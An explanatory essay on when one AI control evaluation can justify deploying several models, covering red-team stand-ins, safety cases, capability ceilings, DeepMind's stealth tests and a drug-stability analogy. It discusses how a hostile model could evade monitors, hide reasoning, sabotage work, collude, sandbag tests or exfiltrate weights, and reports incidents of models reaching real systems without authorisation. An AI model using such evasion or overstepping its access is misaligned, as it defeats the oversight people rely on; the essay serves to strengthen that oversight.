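# When one AI control evaluation can cover many models

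## What a control evaluation shows and why one might cover many models

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent serious harm if the model were trying to cause it. Companies run these tests mainly for AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, writing and running code, reading files and sending messages, often inside the company that built them. Typically, another model reads what the agent does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, people investigate the alarms, and permissions keep the agent away from files and machines it doesn't need. A company can run the test without believing that the model is hostile.

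Large developers together release a new model every few weeks, and a new model may be better at evading the safeguards than anything the evaluators tried. The result of a control evaluation designed with one model in mind may therefore not apply to the next, and repeating the evaluation for each release is slow and expensive. The alternative is to run one evaluation under pessimistic assumptions and apply its result to a range of models, including some not yet built. Whether this can work depends on what the evaluation measured.

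### The test in outline

Most models simply do the jobs they are given, so evaluators need a stand-in for a hostile model. The stand-in can be a model instructed or trained to pursue a harmful goal, a human red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), or a mixture of both. The evaluators place it in a copy of the setting where the real model will work, with the safeguards running, and give it normal jobs along with a harmful aim, such as getting a confidential file out of the company. They then count how often it succeeds, for example 3 times in 300 attempts, or 1 percent. From that figure, with some allowance for error, they estimate how often a hostile model would do the same harm in real use.

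Using a good stand-in takes a lot of skilled labor. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an account of work by the independent evaluator METR, describes one exercise in which a skilled red-teamer spent three weeks inside a single company, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with instructions to imagine being an evil Claude.

Low harm rates also take many trials to establish. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So 300 attempts without a success support the claim that p is below 1 in 100, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a bound of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 attempts without a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the harm rate below which a clean benchmark result stops being adequate evidence of safety,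 and finds that this rate also shrinks only as 1/n. By that standard, the eight test suites Kaur audited were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Assuming that the model is hostile avoids part of this problem. A model that turned harmful in one job out of a million would look harmless in almost any test of its ordinary conduct. The stand-in attempts harm every time, so evaluators can measure how well the safeguards work without waiting for a rare event. The result is roughly how often a model would succeed if it attacked and were no better at attacking than the stand-in.

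### Capability and propensity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risk, gives three conditions for AI systems to escape human control: capabilities that could undermine that control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence similarly, under means, motive and opportunity. A control evaluation holds the motive fixed at the worst case and measures how much opportunity the safeguards leave, so the remaining difference between models is their means.

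*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capability as what a model can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a stricter definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". "Trying" here requires only that prompting or training can direct the model at the task, not that the model has intentions.

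Ability and propensity are also modeled differently. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) start from a standard formula in the theory of exams. A test-taker of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply it rises, so more ability always means a better chance. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. The product rises and then falls as θ increases, so success is likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, but someone too cautious or too reckless will not choose it.

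Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used prompts to push six families of models in either direction along such scales and measured how far each moved. Models with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in performance. Someone who knows only a model's capabilities therefore can't predict a good part of its behavior.

A control evaluation can apply to more than one model because attackers can be ranked by skill. If safeguards held against a skilled attacker, then in principle they should hold against any less skilled one in the same position, as long as the safeguards and the work stay the same. Evidence of good behaviour doesn't carry over to new models in this way, because a new model can be weaker than its predecessor at everything and still behave worse. Ten thousand harmless conversations with one model are evidence about that model, and even then a different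 prompt can be enough to change how it behaves.

That advantage is only relative, because capabilities are hard to measure too. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that unexpected capabilities and propensities are often discovered only after a system is deployed. They judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

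### Safety cases

Developers need more than an estimated harm rate to decide whether to deploy the model. They can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and has since spread to other fields, including healthcare and high-rise buildings.

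*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues work through a small example in which an AI developer argues that a hypothetical agent inside the company will not leak sensitive information. The evidence is a control evaluation in which a red team deliberately builds models that try to leak such information in an imitation of the workplace. For this evidence to support the claim, the developer has to show that the red team brought out the models' full ability to leak data, that the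 safeguards work at least as well in the real workplace as in the imitation, and that it estimated the probability of a leak cautiously from the test results.

Suppose the developer now swaps in a new model and changes nothing else. The point about the red team has to be rechecked, because the stand-in may not have been as good at leaking data as the new model would be. The point about the safeguards carries over more easily, but not automatically, since one model's output may be harder for a monitor to judge than another's.

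A safety case also has a scope, the conditions under which its argument holds. In a sample case from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the scope includes a buffer for improvements to a single system. The buffer covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training. Once the system outgrows it, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. Letting one control evaluation cover many models extends this idea to systems that may have little in common except that they all score below some threshold.

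Buhl and colleagues cite the objection that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners think they work. Lee and colleagues add that AI presents a particular difficulty, because a traditional safety case depends on a stable design, whereas people discover a model's capabilities after training it, and a supplier may update the model without notice.

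*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that Anthropic planned to make three independent arguments when it assessed the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4: that the model was unable to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that the company would catch it in time. None was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". Alignment tests were reassuring but could not rule out a rare lapse. No frontier developer had all the monitoring infrastructure that a compelling control argument would need.

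An argument from capability ceilings combines elements of two of these. Someone making it accepts that the model could do harm if nobody were watching, and claims only that the model lacks the skill to get past a particular set of safeguards. This is a weaker claim than saying the model is unable to do harm at all, so it may stay true of models for longer.

### Why a transferable result would be useful

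The same project gives some idea of how much work a control evaluation can take, though it was broader than one. It took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people, and three newer models were already out when Anthropic (2025) finalised the report. Bowman says much of the work went into finding out who in the company would notice odd behaviour, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. Most of those findings should depend little on which model is running, and Bowman thought later reports could go faster by building on the work already done.

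In the pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed whole companies instead of single models. The assessment covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month in early 2026, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. It expected the finding about robustness to weaken substantially within months. Any result that depends on limited capability will similarly stop holding as models improve, even if no one can predict exactly when.

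Developers already use results from one model to judge another, in a cruder way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "relative capability assessments" as a common method. A developer might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model the developer had judged safe enough to release.

Transfer could matter most to organisations that cannot run a control evaluation at all. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A small company using one as an in-house agent may have no red team, but a larger developer may have tested similar safeguards against a stronger stand-in model the year before. The small company would have to copy the safeguards as well as cite the result, because the evaluation does not cover the model when someone runs it without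 them.

*How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents?*, a 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed fitting control evaluations to the measured capability profile of the model a developer plans to deploy, partly to make control measures more cost-effective.

### Four covert capabilities

The relevant part of such a profile is a model's covert capabilities, the abilities it would need to undermine oversight unnoticed. A capability ceiling is the highest measured level of a given capability at which a control result is supposed to hold. A covered model is one to which the existing result applies without a new control evaluation, because the model falls below every ceiling.

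Which capabilities need a ceiling is debatable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven that bear on loss of control, including persuasion and self-replication, and finds no agreement among experts on which combination would be enough to cause it. The list of four below is narrower, covering only what a model would need to get past a given set of safeguards undetected.

Stealth is the ability to carry out an unauthorised task and keep it secret. For example, a shop assistant might serve customers all day, steal a little from the till, and produce receipts that add up at closing time. This is hard because the shop assistant has to do both jobs at once while appearing to do only one.

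Subtle sabotage is deliberately poor or flawed work that passes for honest effort or honest error. For example, a mechanic might leave a bolt slightly loose, and when the part fails a month later, everyone blames wear. The harm is in the assigned work itself rather than in a separate task, and a reviewer who finds the fault still has to decide whether it was a mistake.

Steganography is hiding information inside text that looks ordinary, as when the first letters of the lines in a prisoner's letter about the weather spell out a date. Opaque reasoning is a related ability to reason without leaving a readable trace in written output. People do this when they work out a sum in their heads and write down only the answer. Either ability would weaken safeguards that depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer or an action.

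Coordination is joint action by several copies or models, with or without a channel for messages. For example, two friends without phones who lose each other in a crowd may both walk to the fountain because each expects the other to think of it. Coordination without messages gives a monitor nothing to intercept, and copies of one model may be good at it because they are likely to reason alike. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents that share a base model may also fail in correlated ways, though in early 2026 there was little empirical evidence of either correlated failure or collusion. Correlated failure requires no plan, but it could still defeat a safeguard in which one copy of a model checks another's work.

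## The argument from capability ceilings, premise by premise

One control evaluation covers a range of models if no model in the range could do more harm than the stand-in did. The evaluation supports that conclusion only under several assumptions, which are easier to keep apart with some notation.

Let h(M, D) be the chance that a model M causes unacceptable harm in a deployment D, given that it tries. D stands for the whole setting: the safeguards, the model's permissions, and the type and amount of work it does. Whether M would try is a separate question. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, also estimates the chance of an attempt separately from its chance of success.

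The argument has five premises:

1. h never falls when a listed capability rises and everything else stays the same.
2. The list of capabilities is complete, so two models that match on every listed capability have the same h in the same deployment.
3. The stand-in was at or above every ceiling at once.
4. The new model really is below every ceiling.
5. The new model works in the same deployment D that the evaluators tested.

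The conclusion is that the new model's h is no higher than the stand-in's.

The proof raises the new model's levels of stealth, subtle sabotage, steganography and coordination to the stand-in's levels, one at a time, while premise 5 keeps D fixed. Premises 3 and 4 guarantee that each change is a rise, so by premise 1 h never falls. After all four changes, the model matches the stand-in on everything listed, so by premise 2 it has the stand-in's h. The new model's original h was therefore no higher than the stand-in's.

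The argument is valid, so any objection has to be to a premise. Premise 4 fails if a model scores low on purpose, or if the evaluators don't bring out its full ability. The other four can fail even when every score is accurate.

### Harm that needs no stealth

Premise 1 is easy to defend if h means the chance that a model's best possible attack succeeds. A stronger model can do anything a weaker one can, including crude attacks, so extra skill only adds options. But a real stand-in may not pick its best attack, and the evaluators' instructions may steer it away from crude ones.

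Suppose evaluators tell a stand-in to destroy some records without anyone noticing, and count a run as a success only if the records are gone and no alarm went off. The stand-in is careful and succeeds in 2 percent of runs. A clumsier model destroys the records in 30 percent of runs but sets off the alarm every time, so it scores zero under the same rules. The evaluators have measured the chance of undetected harm, but premise 1 has to hold for harm of any kind, detected or not.

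Anthropic considers a similar case when it assesses the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server. For Mythos Preview, it thinks the most likely cause would be an especially bad workaround for some obstacle in a long, difficult task, and it does not believe the model would try to hide this. A ceiling on stealth does not protect against actions the model makes no attempt to hide. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also found the model's limits strongly reassuring about harms that take long, reliable and hidden work, but less reassuring about harms that a single action could cause.

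The obvious repair is to count a run as harmful whenever the harm happens before anyone could stop it, even if an alarm was raised. How useful an alarm is then depends on the harm. If an agent puts a flaw into code that is still waiting for review, an alarm later that day may be soon enough, but no later alarm will help if the agent publishes a secret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses reversible and irreversible threats under separate claims, and a control evaluation could count them separately for the same reason.

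A developer can also narrow the claim. The *Alignment Risk Update* excludes "honest mistakes" from its threat model, though it keeps harm that arises as a side effect of misaligned action. If a control result also excludes honest mistakes, a weak model's tendency to make them is no longer a counterexample to premise 1. Those mistakes still need handling, but backups and ordinary reliability testing are better suited to that than a red team.

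With both repairs, premise 1 seems reasonable to methodical evaluators for deliberate attacks, provided that the stand-in is allowed to attack crudely. They can also check it by running a deliberately weak model through the same evaluation. If the weak model ever does more harm than the strong one, either the scoring or the premise is wrong.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) helps explain why the original scoring went wrong. It requires a capability threshold to correspond strongly to the threat it is meant to track, and requires evaluators to agree on the threshold while they design the test rather than after results come in. A ceiling on stealth corresponds only to covert threats.

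### What the list may leave out

Premise 2 is harder to defend, because two models with identical covert capabilities can still differ in ways that matter.

Speed matters because people need time to investigate an alarm. Investigators who could have stopped a stand-in that took an hour may be too late for a model that takes a minute. The number of copies also matters. If each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in harm, 1,000 runs have about a 63 percent chance of at least one harmful outcome. Persistent memory could let a model use what it learned in one job during the next, and a test whose stand-in started every job afresh would not have shown this. Anthropic notes that most of its agents receive no information about the automated monitoring that reviews their work afterwards, and that they are generally bad at guessing what it consists of. A model that had read a description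 of the monitoring could be harder to catch, even with the same skills.

Developers have not settled on a list either. For Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran three tests of sabotage skills: carrying out a hidden side task, doing worse at research without getting caught, and devising a strategy against intermittent oversight. In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, it examined opaque reasoning, keeping secrets, and "careful and decisive action", which means recognising good opportunities and passing up bad ones. Anthropic had no test designed specifically for that last ability, so it adapted others. None of the four ceilings in the argument covers this ability, unless stealth includes good timing.

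Anthropic claims that the dangers it lists, plus others with similar causes and remedies, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. It does not say that the list is complete, and it says that nobody understands the space of such risks deeply. By August 2026 Anthropic had made "threat modeling is sufficient" a separate claim from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This separation is sensible because it lets a reviewer accept the test results and still reject the list. One limitation listed in the same report is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

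Evaluators don't need to turn every factor into a ceiling. If h also depends on some unlisted factor z, such as speed, the proof still holds as long as z was at least as favourable to the stand-in as it will be to the new model. The developer can arrange this by treating z as part of the deployment, for example by limiting how many copies run at once or by clearing the model's memory between jobs. Premise 5 then requires those limits to stay in place. Or the evaluators can give the stand-in the most favourable value of z they can think of, such as full documentation of the safeguards. Speed is hard to handle either way, since slowing a model down costs money and a slow stand-in can't be made fast, so it may need its own ceiling.

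Low scores on the listed capabilities are also some evidence about factors nobody has thought of, since a model that is bad at four kinds of covert work is probably bad at a fifth. This inference depends on how strongly these abilities have correlated in past models. It would be weakest for a model with an ability that none of its predecessors had.

### Two strong stand-ins do not make one

Premise 3 requires a single stand-in that reached all the ceilings together. It would be much easier to use one stand-in good at stealth and another good at subtle sabotage, and to set each ceiling at the higher of their two scores. An example with invented numbers shows the problem with this method.

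Suppose a harmful code change must get past an automated monitor that reads the agent's activity, and then past a person who reviews the code. Passing the monitor takes stealth, and passing the reviewer takes subtle sabotage. Suppose also that the two outcomes are independent, so the chance of harm is the product of the two pass rates.

| Model | Passes the monitor | Passes the reviewer | Causes harm |
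|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in A | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Stand-in B | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| New model | 70% | 70% | 49% |

Each stand-in did harm in 4 percent of attempts. The new model scores below the best stand-in on each skill, so it looks covered if each skill has a separate ceiling of 80. But it actually does harm in 48 percent of attempts, twelve times the rate of either stand-in.

The gap is so large because the safeguards come in layers. An attacker who is poor at one layer fails there, however good it is at the other, so neither A nor B showed how much its strength could help an attack succeed. If the monitor and the reviewer guarded two unconnected routes to the same harm, and an attacker could try both, stand-in A would succeed in 81 percent of attempts and the new model in 91 percent. The separate tests would still understate the danger, but only slightly. Developers mostly use layers.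 For some of the dangers in its April 2026 assessment, Anthropic relies on colleagues noticing odd behaviour, automated monitoring and code review together.

A and B support two separate sets of ceilings. A model is covered if it is below A on both skills or below B on both skills. For example, A's result covers a model that passes the monitor 60 percent of the time and the reviewer 4 percent of the time. Neither result covers the 70/70 model, and a set of ceilings can't combine A's stealth with B's sabotage.

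Covering the 70/70 model would take a stand-in that is strong in both skills, and such a model might not exist when the evaluation takes place. People on the red team might supply the missing skill, or the evaluators could assume that the monitor always fails and measure how often stand-in B passes the reviewer. That assumption gives an upper bound of 80 percent, which is safe but not very useful. Multiplying the two best pass rates gives 64 percent, but this is valid only if passing one layer is independent of passing the other. If the same subtle changes tend to deceive both layers, the true figure for a model at both ceilings could be anywhere up to 80 percent.

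### Models that no single scale can rank

Any two models can be ranked on a single capability, but when several capabilities matter, model X counts as no more capable than model Y only if X is at or below Y on every one of them. This is a partial order, which means that some pairs of models can't be ranked. If X is better at stealth and Y is better at coordination, neither is below the other, and a control result for one implies nothing about the other.

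It may be common for neither of two models to lead on every relevant capability. If four coin tosses decided which model led on each of four capabilities, one model would lead on all four only 1 time in 8. Real capabilities tend to rise together, so one model should lead on all four more often than that. Even so, when Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, neither led on every test. Mythos Preview was better at completing a hidden side task while writing out long reasoning. Opus 4.6 was better at keeping a password secret through a long conversation and at performing a harmless action at a specified low rate. On another side-task test, which model did better depended on the setting.

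On these results, a control evaluation that used Mythos Preview would not strictly cover Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable overall than any earlier model. An evaluation that used Opus 4.6 would not cover Mythos Preview either. Anthropic found the models' order surprising and considered whether Mythos Preview had underperformed on purpose, but judged this unlikely.

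Keeping a password from a persistent questioner may have little to do with getting past a code reviewer. If so, the developer should drop the password test, which would make the two models easier to compare, but should do so before seeing which model scores higher. Averaging the scores is a worse solution. It ranks every pair of models, but only by assuming how much one skill counts against another, such as ten points of stealth for ten points of coordination, and nothing in the evaluation shows that those weights match the harm the skills could cause.

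Claims about "less capable" models have the same problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development is very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anyone making such a claim has to explain what "less capable" means. That is probably easier for research ability than for covert capabilities, because a model that is weaker in general can still be better at lying.

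### When the deployment changes

Premise 5 fails if the stand-in could only read files and the new model can also change them, so the old result does not apply. It also fails if the monitor is new, or if the work changes from writing test code to running the company's servers. Lee and colleagues point out that further training or new software around the model can also change the risks.

Better models tend to get more freedom, which makes the premise fail in a less obvious way. Anthropic said that Opus 4's unreliability greatly affected how widely the company used it and what access it had. Mythos Preview, a much more reliable model, works more autonomously than any of its predecessors. So a new model can be below every ceiling on covert capabilities but much better at ordinary work, and within a few weeks people may have given it permissions the stand-in never had, without anyone deciding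 to change D.

D can change as long as it becomes no more favourable to an attacker. Taking permissions away is fine. Replacing the monitor can help an attacker, even if the new monitor catches more. Suppose a team can investigate 50 alarms a day, the old monitor raised 40, and the new one raises 500. If the team picks at random, each real alarm now has only a 1 in 10 chance of being investigated. And if a company uses its newest model both to do the work and to monitor it, switching to a weaker model weakens the monitor as well. The worker may be below every ceiling, but the stand-in was tested against stronger safeguards.

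D can also differ from what everybody believes it to be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case, the model was told during a cybersecurity test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of these by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August 2026 it found the fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity.

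These were capability tests, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. But they do weaken the case for taking a written description of D on trust. All four tests came from the same outside partner, and the error went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. A developer relying on premise 5 should probably test the actual settings before carrying a result over, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

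### When an assumption is conservative

An assumption in a control evaluation is conservative if replacing it with the truth could only lower the estimated harm. Giving the stand-in a full description of the safeguards is usually conservative, because a real model would know less, but some other assumptions that sound pessimistic are not conservative.

Ordering the stand-in to attack gives it as strong a motive as any model could have, but may make it worse at hiding its intent than a model that had picked up a harmful aim in training. The order is in the prompt, so the stand-in has to work through its task without mentioning something it has just read. The other model would have no such text in front of it. Anthropic says that having secret information in the prompt may make secrets harder to keep, and counts this among the main limits on its confidence in its own results.

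The harm rate from the control evaluation would be too low even if the stand-in and the new model took the same test under the same handicap. An equal handicap may let the test rank the two models correctly, but a hostile model in real use would attack without the handicap. The new model could therefore be weaker than the stand-in, as the scores indicate, and still do more harm than the stand-in did with the order in its prompt.

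Training can err in the other direction and overestimate what a model can do. Evaluators could train a model directly against a monitor that reads its chain of thought, rewarding the model whenever the monitor flags nothing, but Anthropic believes a simple version of this would produce unrealistically high performance. It suggests instead training a hidden goal into the model, then observing how well it keeps that goal secret during ordinary work. The prompt then contains no secret and no artificial-looking instructions, so the model also has less reason to suspect a test.

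An inflated score for a new model is conservative, because at worst the developer runs a control evaluation it didn't need. An inflated score for the stand-in is not conservative, because it can set the ceiling too high. Suppose the stand-in's real skill is 50 on some scale, and training against one particular monitor raises its test score to 80 without making it any better against the monitor in the control evaluation. The developer sets the ceiling at 80. A new model with a real skill of 70 then counts as covered, although it is a better attacker than anything the evaluators tried.

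A single set of tests can overestimate some capabilities and underestimate others. Anthropic calls its test of acting at a specified low rate artificially easy, because the model can reason openly about each decision, whereas a model with something to hide could not. That doesn't offset the difficulty of hiding a secret that is in the prompt, because the two errors affect different capabilities and each ceiling has to hold separately.

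Evaluations can also be too conservative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that such evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. In the argument from capability ceilings, a stronger stand-in covers more models but also does more harm in the evaluation. If a stand-in at level 50 succeeds in 1 percent of attempts and one at level 80 succeeds in 6 percent, a developer willing to accept 2 percent can use only the result from level 50. The useful ceiling is the highest level at which the safeguards still perform acceptably, and testing a stronger stand-in only shows where they stop doing so.

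### Bracketing in drug testing

Drug regulators already have rules for testing the extremes of a range and inferring the rest. A manufacturer must show how long a medicine stays stable in storage, and one medicine may come in many strengths and package sizes. The ICH Q1D guideline, published in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *Bracketing and Matrixing designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002), allows a shortcut called bracketing. Its example is a product in three strengths (50, 75 and 100 mg) and three container sizes (15, 100 and 500 ml), with three batches of each strength. Full testing would take 27 sets of samples at each time point, but bracketing takes 12 because the manufacturer tests only the lowest and highest strengths in the smallest and largest containers.

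The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* confirms that a consolidated guideline has replaced Q1D and its companions. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that the new guideline appeared on 26 November 2026, with several changes from the April 2025 draft. That draft, from ICH, the international council that writes these guidelines, kept the main conditions for bracketing, so judging by the drafts, the substance of Q1D seems to have changed little.

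Bracketing is appropriate only if the manufacturer can show that the samples it tests are the extremes. The different strengths should have identical or closely related formulations, such as tablets pressed from different amounts of the same granules. If the extremes differ in stability, the manufacturer must treat everything in between as no more stable than the less stable extreme.

The guideline also warns that if container size and fill both vary, the manufacturer should not assume that the largest and smallest containers are the extremes. The relevant factor may be something like the ratio of surface area to volume, which could be worst in an ordinary-looking package in the middle of the range. Premise 3 needs the same care. Using one stand-in for stealth and another for subtle sabotage is like testing the strongest tablet in the smallest container and the weakest tablet in the largest,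 but never the strongest in the largest. The guideline's example includes all four combinations of these strengths and sizes.

Bracketing tests both ends of the range, whereas the argument from capability ceilings tests only the top. Bracketing assumes that h in the middle of the range is no higher than the larger of its values at the two ends. Premise 1 makes the stronger assumption that h is always highest at the top. Evaluators who doubted premise 1 because of clumsy harm could rely on the weaker assumption instead and test both a weak and a strong stand-in. This takes two stand-ins for one capability, but testing every combination of high and low for four capabilities would take 16, which is a good reason to try to make premise 1 true through better scoring.

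The condition about formulations is the hardest to carry over. Q1D says that bracketing generally should not apply where different strengths contain different excipients, the inactive ingredients that hold a tablet together or give it its colour. Two tablets containing the same drug can age differently because their excipients differ. Models from different developers, or from one developer before and after a major change in training, may be more like tablets with different excipients than like two strengths of the same tablet. A cautious developer could therefore limit a control result to models built much like the stand-in, and run a new control evaluation after a major change in training even if every score is still below its ceiling.

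## Tests of stealth

Stealth takes more than one ability. To misbehave without being caught, a model has to act without anyone noticing, say nothing about it later, and wait until it isn't being watched. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another, so each ability needs its own ceiling.

The ceiling for acting unnoticed would be the share of unauthorised tasks that the stand-in completed without a given monitor raising an alarm. If the stand-in managed 10 percent, a covered model would have to score below 10 percent on the same tasks with the same monitor. The ceiling for keeping a secret would be the share of conversations in which the stand-in revealed nothing under questioning. Choosing a good moment is harder to measure, but one option is the stand-in's success rate on only the tasks it chose to attempt. A model that succeeds in 4 percent of all tasks but 40 percent of the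 ones it picks has good judgement, which its overall success rate would not show.

### Google DeepMind's suite

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out what it is, where it is running and what constrains it, and to use that knowledge. It probably matters most for choosing a good moment to act.

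Each stealth test gives the model an ordinary job, a secret aim and some form of oversight. The model is instructed to pursue the secret aim, so the tests measure ability rather than inclination. The automated monitors cannot read the model's chain of thought, because Phuong and colleagues wanted a conclusion that would hold without that safeguard.

| Test | Secret aim | Human score (people tested) | Best model score |
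|---|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Make a user miss a meeting and leave no evidence | 76 out of 100 (5) | 65 out of 100 |
| Decision sabotage | Get a person to choose the weaker job applicant without becoming suspicious | 32% (34) | 45% |
| Strategic rule breaking | Break rules to resolve more customer tickets, despite spot checks | 45–49% (5) | 49% |
| Classifier evasion | Send secret information past a monitor that reads every email but makes mistakes | 56% (18) | 16% |
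| Oversight pattern | Send secret information past a monitor that makes no mistakes but skips some emails | 23–34% (7) | 35% |

The two ranges in the human column are bounds that follow from which models passed.

To pass a stealth test, a model had to beat the better half of the people who took it. Phuong and colleagues were interested in the 95th percentile of human ability, but had too few people to estimate it. When only five people took a test, the better half was two or three people.

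In the situational-awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a user's computer and has a task it cannot finish because of an obstacle nobody has mentioned, such as a tool it needs being switched off. It has to notice the obstacle and change its own settings. A model passes if its success rate is above 20 percent.

Seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, took the tests. No model passed more than two stealth tests or three situational-awareness tests, and every model failed four of the eleven situational-awareness tests on every attempt. Phuong and colleagues report the overall stealth result as two tests out of five. Their table of results also marks a pass on strategic rule breaking for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at greater length, which would bring the number of stealth tests passed by at least one model to three. This doesn't change their conclusion, which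 depends on how many tests a single model passes.

In the decision-sabotage test, people choosing alone almost always picked the better applicant, but those with a secretly hostile assistant picked the wrong one between 35 and 56 percent of the time, which surprised the experimenters. The two Gemini models tested were more successful than human saboteurs, although the difference was not statistically significant. Much of their advantage may have come from speed. When the experimenters made Gemini 2.5 Pro answer more slowly, its rate of unsuspected sabotage fell by 8 percentage points, which was most of the gap between it and the humans. The score therefore partly measures speed, and a slow model could fall below a ceiling on it while being just as stealthy as a faster one.

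### From failed tests to a claim of inability

Phuong and colleagues used these results in a safety case arguing that the models could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal the developer does not share. They assume that a scheming model would face about as much oversight, such as code review and security monitoring, as a human employee doing the same work. Such oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. A model would therefore need to be as stealthy as those people, and it would also need a basic understanding of its own situation. The tests are easier than real sabotage, so a model that fails them should be unable to carry it out, though passing them would not show that a model is dangerous.

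The safety case holds for a model and its immediate successors if the model passes fewer than four of the five stealth tests or fewer than nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests. A model could therefore pass all eleven situational-awareness tests and three stealth tests and still count as incapable of severe harm.

Moderate changes to the pass marks would not have altered the verdict, but extending it to successor models is harder to justify from these results. On the test of covering its tracks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100 and Deep Think scored 65. This 47-point gap within one family is larger than the gap between any two of the other models. On the oversight-pattern test, Pro succeeded in 35 percent of attempts and Deep Think in none. The confidence interval for Deep Think's result reaches 28 percent, which implies only about ten attempts, so the true drop may be smaller.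 Even so, a developer who had tested only Pro could have predicted little about Deep Think's performance.

The scores for models from other companies are also less certain. Phuong and colleagues searched for the best prompts using Gemini and then reused them for the other models, which may have been more capable than they showed.

### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) reports the results of an independent review. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, using a method used to examine safety cases in established safety-critical industries.

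The researchers judged support for each claim by how much more likely the test results would be if it were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on these particular tests. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real deployment, because it could have failed due to the narrow set of tests or the absence of the tools, memory and surrounding software it would have in deployment.

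An example with invented numbers shows how weak the support can be. Suppose a harmless model would fail the suite 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one would fail it 60 percent of the time because the tests miss some of its skills. After seeing a failure, someone who had thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the model is harmless at only 61 percent. The reviewers declined to give such figures because the inputs would be too subjective.

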